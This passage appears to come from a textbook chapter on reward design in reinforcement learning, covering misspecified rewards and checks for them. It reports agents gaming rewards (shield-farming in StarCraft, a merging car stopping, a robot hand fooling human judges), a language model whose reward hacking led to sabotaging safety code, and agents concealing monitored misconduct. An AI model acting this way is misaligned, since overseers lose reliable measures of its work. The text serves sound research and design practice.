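This can happen even when the penalty for crashing looks large. Suppose a car earns 1 for every 10 metres of progress and loses 100 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400, while a parked car earns nothing. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training. Discounting wouldn't make parking better in this example, because the penalty comes last and so shrinks the most.

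The other two rewards ranked the crash below parking but still allowed far too much risk. Let p be the probability of arriving safely. Driving is worth the same as staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. If arriving is worth 100, parking 0 and crashing −300, then p = 0.75. The car should drive whenever at least three trips in four end safely. If the route is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that allows one crash every 35 kilometres.

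Knox and colleagues compared each reward's threshold with a rough estimate of how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow crashes 2,000 times as often. One of the nine was for a racing video game, to which real safety standards don't apply.

A large crash penalty can teach an untrained car never to move, so designers may have a reason to keep it low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. The designer should still judge the car by the proper penalty throughout.

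Knox and colleagues were able to ask the designers of eight of the driving rewards how they had worked, and all eight had used trial and error. The researchers accept this method for tuning a separate shaping reward, and they accept changes to the base reward if watching the agent has taught the designer something about what the task requires. But if the designer changes the base reward just because the agent does badly under it, a higher score no longer means better driving.

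### Rewards that keep paying in games

Even a sensible reward can fail because of a detail of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several caused by added or substitute rewards. In one, a team of agents fought battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units' health and shields so that the agents would get feedback during the fight. But the shields of one faction, the Protoss, regenerate. Against Protoss units, the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, instead of killing the units when they could.

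Suppose agents are rewarded for the damage they do, and an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. Killing it earns 150 once, but each time its shields recover, the agents can earn another 50 by depleting them again. If the designers had used damage as a potential, the agents would have lost 50 each time the shields recovered. Dharna and colleagues report that after the designers closed this loophole, the agents broke the simulator.

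In NetHack, a dungeon game, the player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed too rarely to learn from a reward for winning, so researchers commonly use the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

The Pokémon agent that got stuck watching animations received a novelty bonus for any screen that differed enough from those in its memory. Moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens in its starting town. Raising the threshold for a new screen let the agent explore the rest of the map. The original bonus would probably have worked in a town without animations, just as the StarCraft loophole didn't exist against enemies whose shields stayed down.

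Dharna and colleagues chose these accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often added rewards fail.

### When a better learner does worse

Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents are more likely to exploit faulty rewards. They built four environments (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game) and wrote nine faulty rewards for them. The misweighted rewards had the right terms in the wrong proportions, the mis-scoped ones measured the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, and the rest replaced the intended quantity with a related one. The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing their network size, their training time, how finely they could control their actions and the noise in their observations.

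More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Five of the nine faulty rewards led to this failure, and in four cases the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at some level of capability.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a busy motorway. The intended goal is a short average journey time, but the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merge, while those with larger networks stop the car on the slip road. Stopping can produce a higher average speed than merging. Suppose ten cars on the motorway travel at 25 metres per second, and merging would slow all eleven cars to 20. If the joining car stops instead, the average is 10 × 25 / 11 = 22.7 metres per second, so the proxy reward is higher even though the stopped car never arrives.

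An agent passing one test doesn't show that misweighting is harmless. Pan and colleagues class the misweighted reward in the Atari game as harmless, but one of their graphs shows the true reward falling with longer training.

Agents often learn a policy that isn't the best one under their training reward, so a flaw in the reward can stay hidden until a better learner finds it. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. A designer who tests a reward by briefly training a small network may miss behaviour that the same reward produces in a larger one.

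Dharna and colleagues later concluded from case studies that large models trained on internet data still exploit flawed objectives, and that their wider abilities can make such failures worse. The case studies don't compare models of different capability on the same reward, so they are weaker evidence of a trend than the experiments with small agents.

A model that learns to hack its reward can also start to misbehave in other ways, as Anthropic (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code for safety research, although the training rewarded neither. Telling the model during training that cheating was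 acceptable in that setting largely prevented this other misconduct, though the model still cheated. Because the researchers supplied the cheats, the experiment can't show how often such misconduct would develop without their help.

### Checks before training

Designers can find some of these errors before training. They can write a few good and bad runs by hand and calculate each run's return using the same reward, discount factor, time limit and rules for ending an episode as in training. The bad runs should include doing nothing, quitting early and stopping just short of the goal. If a bad run has a higher return than a good one, the reward needs to be revised.

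Osei did this for the robot that could hide dirt under rugs, running two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it reached, and the other always took dirt to the bin. Their final sensor scores were almost the same, at 24.0 for covering and 23.9 for delivering, so the sensor reward did not favor delivery. On the true measure, the covering policy scored 0 and the delivering policy averaged 3.6.

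The same comparison is useful once an agent has learned something odd. Knox and colleagues suggest editing the agent's run just enough to remove the odd behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited runs.

This test only covers runs that someone thinks of. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf on it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Few designers would have listed that as a bad run. A reward can also pass in one layout and fail in another. Booth's participants, for example, designed rewards that worked only when the food and water were close together.

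For each positive reward term, the designer can also check whether the agent can earn it, return to its earlier state and earn it again. In a small task without randomness or discounting, a program can search all the states for loops whose total reward is positive. With discounting, the designer also has to compare the value of repeating the loop with the value of finishing the task.

Large tasks have too many states to search this way, but the designer can train an agent on the added terms alone, with no base reward. If the agent keeps collecting reward from them without getting closer to the goal, it has found a loop. This test would probably have exposed the StarCraft agents' trick with the shields. It can miss a loop that takes more skill than the test agent has, and it won't find a bad policy that involves no loop, such as driving until the car crashes. Some loops are also intentional,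 as when a walking robot repeats the same leg movements and should earn reward for each step forward.

### Checks during training

While the agent trains, the designer can log the base reward and each added term separately, and should regularly test the policy on the base reward alone. If the training return rises while the base return falls, the agent is probably exploiting an added term, which the designer can identify from the separate logs.

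With potential-based shaping, the logs also provide an exact check on the code. If the potential is 0 at the end, the discounted shaping rewards in each complete run should add up to −Φ(s₀). A different total may mean that the code leaves out γ, uses the wrong final potential or rescales the rewards during the run.

Logging can't reveal a flaw in the base reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgements of whether it had grasped an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A log of those judgements would have shown success. Adding visual cues for depth helped people judge correctly. An agent penalised for a monitored sign of misconduct can also learn to conceal the misconduct, which makes the log less reliable.

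A rising base return can be misleading too. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping may speed up learning but lower the best performance the agent can reach. To check for this, the designer needs a good policy trained without the shaping reward, which may take too long to train.

Removing the added terms one at a time shows what each contributes. The designer trains several new agents without each term, to allow for chance, and compares their base returns with those of agents trained on the full reward. If the agents do as well or better without a term, it may be unnecessary. But this test can miss the effect of terms that overlap. For example, Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that penalises both collisions and the cost of repairs. Removing one of these might change little because the other still discourages damage to the car, but removing both could be disastrous. Testing pairs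 as well takes much longer, because ten added terms make 45 pairs.

A drop in performance after removing a term doesn't prove that the term was useful. If the designer tuned the other weights with that term present, those weights may just need retuning.

The designer can also vary the weights, say from a tenth to ten times their chosen values, as Jeon and colleagues did with their humanoid's posture rewards. If small changes to a weight greatly reduce the base return, the reward may fail when something else in the task changes. The test is worth repeating with another algorithm and discount factor, given the results from Booth and colleagues, and with a larger network and longer training, given those from Pan and colleagues. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to choose the reward, so a problem may first appear in the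 final run.

Varying one weight at a time can miss bad combinations, and changing the weights won't reveal a term that the designer forgot. A car whose reward has no term for passenger comfort may learn to brake and accelerate too hard whatever the weights are. If the base reward also leaves out comfort, the problem won't appear in the logs, and someone will have to notice it by watching or riding in the car.
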